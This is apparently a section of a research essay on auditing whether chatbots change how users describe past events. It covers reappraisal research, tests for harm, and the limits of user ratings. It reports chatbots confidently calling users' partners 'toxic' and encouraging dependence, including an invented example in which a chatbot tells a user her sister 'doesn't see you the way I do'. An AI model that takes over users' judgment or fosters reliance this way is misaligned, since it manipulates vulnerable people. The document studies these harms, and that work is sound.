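A trial with volunteers is better than a search of old chats for finding out whether a chatbot can change how people describe their past. The trial needs two accounts of one chosen event from each person, each person's group assignment, and the conversations about that event, but not years of unrelated chats. Volunteers can also agree in advance to have their accounts linked. In the terms for its interview studies, for example, Anthropic tells participants that it may analyse their answers from several studies together to see how their views change.

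Volunteers may be too unusual to show whether a new memory feature affects ordinary users, so the provider will have to use its own records to answer that question. It doesn't need to link every user's records. If one sampled user in ten has a usable pair, the provider can get the 1,000 pairs per version calculated earlier by searching 20,000 histories. It should tell users about the research and let them refuse. For experiments on emotional well-being, Phang and colleagues argue that users should have to opt in.

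The provider could then release the average difference between the versions, its uncertainty and the share of accounts that the software failed to match. An outside auditor could test the software in a secure environment on volunteers' chats and planted pairs, and check that the provider ran the same version of the software on everyone else's chats. Nobody outside the company would need to read the dismissed user's account of losing her job unless she chose to share it.

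## Judging whether a detected change is a harm

An auditor who has shown that a chatbot changed the job-loss user's account still has to decide whether the change was bad for her. Knowing whether the account became more positive or more negative isn't enough. Someone who describes her past more positively may have recovered, or she may have started making excuses for a person who mistreats her. A more negative account may be distorted, or it may show that she has recognised abuse for the first time.

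A change in how a user describes her past can be harmful in two ways. It may leave her worse off, for example by keeping her in a bad situation. It may also replace her judgment with one she would reject if she knew where it came from, even if she feels better. The four tests below cover both kinds of harm, but each can give the wrong answer.

### When feeling better is a problem

Psychologists use *reappraisal* to mean rethinking a situation to change how it feels. It usually helps. Troy, Willroth and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Resilience*, review evidence that people who reappraise feel less negative and have closer friendships. But the benefit seems to depend on whether they can do anything about the problem. Studies link reappraisal to better psychological health when people can't, and have found no link or a negative one when they can. A likely reason is that bad feelings motivate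 people to act, so someone who has talked herself out of being angry is less likely to complain or leave.

There is some experimental support for this. In studies that Ford and Troy (2019) review, people who used reappraisal to calm themselves accepted more unfair offers in an economic game and took bigger risks in another. (Refusing an offer in such games usually leaves both players with nothing, so accepting isn't clearly a mistake.)

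*Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton. In the weeks after the election, those who reappraised more took less political action. The researchers later randomly assigned some voters to reappraise while watching news footage of Donald Trump. Reappraisal reduced their negative feelings, and people with weaker negative feelings intended to take less political action. The researchers didn't randomise the strength of people's feelings, so the experiments don't fully prove that reappraisal discourages action.

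The most worrying examples come from abusive relationships. Goodfriend and Arriaga (2018), in *Cognitive Reframing of Intimate Partner Aggression*, interviewed 27 women at a domestic violence shelter. Some blamed their partner's violence on drink or trauma, and five blamed themselves. One woman, who went to hospital after her partner kicked her in the stomach, said, "I guess I didn't clean the house the right way." Such explanations can help a woman cope with a relationship she can't yet leave, but can also give her reasons to stay. In an audit, her account might show less anger at her partner, more self-blame and a higher valence, much like the job-loss user's account in July.

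Reappraisal does not always make people less likely to act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Smith et al. (2021) found that reappraisal aimed at increasing socially oriented positive emotions was associated with better mental health and no loss of protective behaviour. In *The Hidden Cost of Control*, a preprint about students whose parents had divorced, reappraisal promoted action but sustained distress. An auditor should therefore check what the user did after adopting the frame rather than assume it made her passive.

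The job-loss user can't undo her dismissal, so seeing it as a push is probably less risky than it would be if she still worked for the same manager. But she might have been able to claim unfair dismissal, and seeing it as a push could have cost her money if it discouraged her from claiming.

### When feeling worse is progress

People often recognise abuse late, and with someone else's help. *Gay, Bisexual, and Other Men Who Have Sex with Men’s Experiences*, a study of partner violence, reports interviews with ten men about relationships that had ended at least a year earlier. Most had recognised the abuse only with insight from friends or professionals, or after the relationship was over. A chatbot that tells a user "that sounds controlling" may be helping as a good friend would, and an auditor who counted every fall in valence as harm would penalise the chatbot for it.

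Many victims of sexual assault don't call it that. Estimates in *It Happened to a Friend of Mine* range from 30% to 88% of assaults. The psychological effects tend to last longer for these victims, often because they don't seek help.

A chatbot can persuade someone to condemn a person who doesn't deserve it. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude confidently called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users ended relationships based on these judgments. Claude had heard only the user's side. The auditor has only that side too, and can't tell from a transcript whether the partner was abusive, but can check whether the user described specific incidents, such as threats, before the chatbot applied the label.

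### Does she stand by the change?

The most direct test is to show the user both accounts and the message where the chatbot introduced the frame, then ask whether she still agrees with what she wrote in July. Her answer should count heavily because it is her past.

People readily defend choices they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures, and participants could be led to give reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* extended this work to moral attitudes, using a survey that covertly changed people's answers.

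Telling people where a preference came from may not remove it. In one experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 22 people made blind choices between faces they had rated equally. They then learned that their choices had been random, but still rated the chosen faces higher than before.

People may examine a frame for their own past more carefully than a choice between faces, since losing a job matters much more than picking a face. Still, a user's agreement that the frame is hers is fairly weak evidence that it is. Her disagreement is more informative, although she may reject a sensible idea just because a machine suggested it. With enough volunteers, an auditor could measure that effect by telling a random half where the frame came from before they answer and the other half afterwards.

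### Is her life going better?

The auditor can also ask about the user's sleep, work and friendships, and whether she has done anything about problems she could change. Her mood alone isn't enough to judge whether a change is a harm. According to *An assessment of appraisals of dating relationship conflicts*, avoiding the problem may protect an abused person's mood while making her less likely to change her situation.

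This test is weak because her life may be going well or badly for other reasons. She may be happier because she found a job, despite a frame that made her ashamed of losing the last one. Someone who has just recognised abuse may feel terrible for months and still end up better off. Research on victims who call their experience rape is mixed. *Mental health of victims of sexual violence in eastern Congo* cites studies in which they recovered faster and blamed themselves less, and another in which they had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

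### Does the change serve the provider?

Some frames benefit the chatbot's provider. If the job-loss user comes to believe that her sister never understood her and only the chatbot did, she will probably use the chatbot more. Sharma and colleagues found statements such as "you're the only one who understands" among users who relied heavily on Claude. An auditor should check whether the chatbot suggested this idea, agreed with it or encouraged the user to talk to other people. Across many users, the auditor can also compare how often the chatbot introduces frames that benefit the provider with how often it introduces others.

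A commercial benefit doesn't prove harm, since a good therapist also earns money when clients come back. A statement that the user lacks other support may be true, since in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other support was absent, estranged or rejected. A harmful frame may also bring the provider no benefit. Checking for a commercial benefit is therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for judging harm.

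### Did she ask for it?

People go to therapy partly to see their past differently. They know and choose this aim, and they can object or leave. People who tried the breakup chatbot *overit* had signed up for something similar. The job-loss user had asked for help with an application, not for help reconsidering whose fault the dismissal was.

Sharma and colleagues argue that doctors have the power to override a patient's judgment because they control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own health. Whether doctors do so depends on whether they act in what the patient considers her best interest. Medicine has ethical training and rules to protect patients from this power. A line in a chatbot's terms of service saying that it "may offer new perspectives" gives users much weaker protection.

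But consenting to the aim doesn't make every result good. Patihis and Herrera note that talk therapy may do harm by leading people to judge their parents more negatively. And undisclosed influence is often harmless, since friends offer new interpretations all the time without asking permission.

### Why user ratings can't replace these tests

Providers already collect user ratings, but the Claude study shows why high ratings are not enough to conclude that users were unharmed. In the study, Claude Opus 4.5 rated 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 on their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The potential was severe when, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or a user systematically left moral judgments to Claude.

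Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8%.

These figures count conversations that could have distorted someone's judgment, whether or not they did. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They found none for value judgments, the category closest to drift, but that isn't very reassuring, because the method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it in the same conversation. It would have counted the job-loss user only if she had come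 to regret adopting "a push I needed" before she closed the chat.

A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations came with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings:

| Type of distortion | Ratings when the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when there were signs it had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
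| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The finding of low ratings is partly circular, because expressions of regret were often among the signs used to identify distorted judgments and actions. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users. But the results make sense if users rate a conversation poorly only once they notice that something went wrong. So a cluster of bad ratings is worth investigating, though a chatbot with good ratings may still be harmful.

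Training a chatbot on what people prefer won't reliably stop it from taking over users' judgment. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to do this, then used a model of human preferences to select among its replies. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgment.

### The same scores with two histories

Suppose the job-loss user's two accounts are the same as before, with a higher valence and more self-blame in July. Either of these invented histories could lie behind them:

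| | First history | Second history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she asked for | Help working out what to do differently in her next job | Help with her CV |
| What the chatbot did | Asked about her last year at work and offered several explanations, including bad management | Kept bringing up the dismissal and called it a push she needed |
| Her view after seeing both accounts | "I'd stopped trying. He still handled it badly." | "I don't know why I wrote that." |
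| Her life since | She took a course, has interviews and talks to her sister | She missed the deadline for a strong unfair dismissal claim and avoids her sister |
| Benefit to the provider | None beyond ordinary use | It told her that her sister "doesn't see you the way I do", and she now uses it every night |

The first history looks benign, even though the user blames herself more. She asked for help with this question, had alternatives to choose from and has used the answer. An auditor who treated all self-blame as harm would get this case wrong.

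The second looks harmful on every test. The missed claim is the strongest evidence, particularly if she wrote in May that there was no point in claiming because it was her own fault. It would still count as a harm even if she stood by her July account, because she lost money she could probably have won.

Real cases will often fall between these two. A reasonable rule is to call a change harmful if there is good evidence that the chatbot contributed to it, and either the change led to a concrete loss or the user rejects it after seeing how it came about. A benefit to the provider or an undisclosed aim makes the case more serious, but neither is enough on its own to make the change a harm.

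### Reporting the result

A report should keep the size of the change, its cause and its harmfulness apart, because the evidence for each differs. Suppose an auditor compares 2,000 users who were offered a memory feature with 2,000 in a random holdback, then interviews a random sample of those who began to blame themselves. The summary might read:

Of users offered the memory feature, 12% began to blame themselves for a past event, compared with 9% of those without it (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% interval 1 to 5). Sixty of the users in the 12% were interviewed, and 18 of them rejected their new view after seeing both accounts (30%, interval 20% to 43%). The feature did not necessarily influence these 18 users.

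The report should include the average result, the results for people whose accounts became more negative, and the number of people who declined an interview. It shouldn't conclude from scores alone that any one person was harmed, because many flagged changes will be noise and the two histories above would produce identical scores.

Telling users about a change also needs care, because it may itself alter how they see the past. A user who is told "The chatbot made you blame yourself" may adopt that frame as readily as the old one. Labels carry a similar risk. Malvini, Criddle and colleagues (2025), in *Nonconsensual Sexual Experience Acknowledgment*, report that about 60% of people with nonconsensual sexual experiences don't use terms like "rape" or "sexual assault", and that imposing a label on them can do harm.

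The auditor should share results only with users who agreed in advance to hear them. She should first ask the user for a fresh account of the event. She can then show the user the two accounts without comment and ask what the user notices, and after that show the chatbot's messages and explain what remains uncertain. The user should be able to stop at any point. If the user's messages suggest that she is in danger from a partner, the auditor should offer details of support services before the audit is finished, and should not tell her what to call the relationship.

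An auditor can also measure how telling people their results affects their later accounts. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, could see their results immediately. The rest could see theirs three months later, after everyone has described the event again. If the two groups' new accounts differ, the audit itself has caused some drift, and the report should include it.
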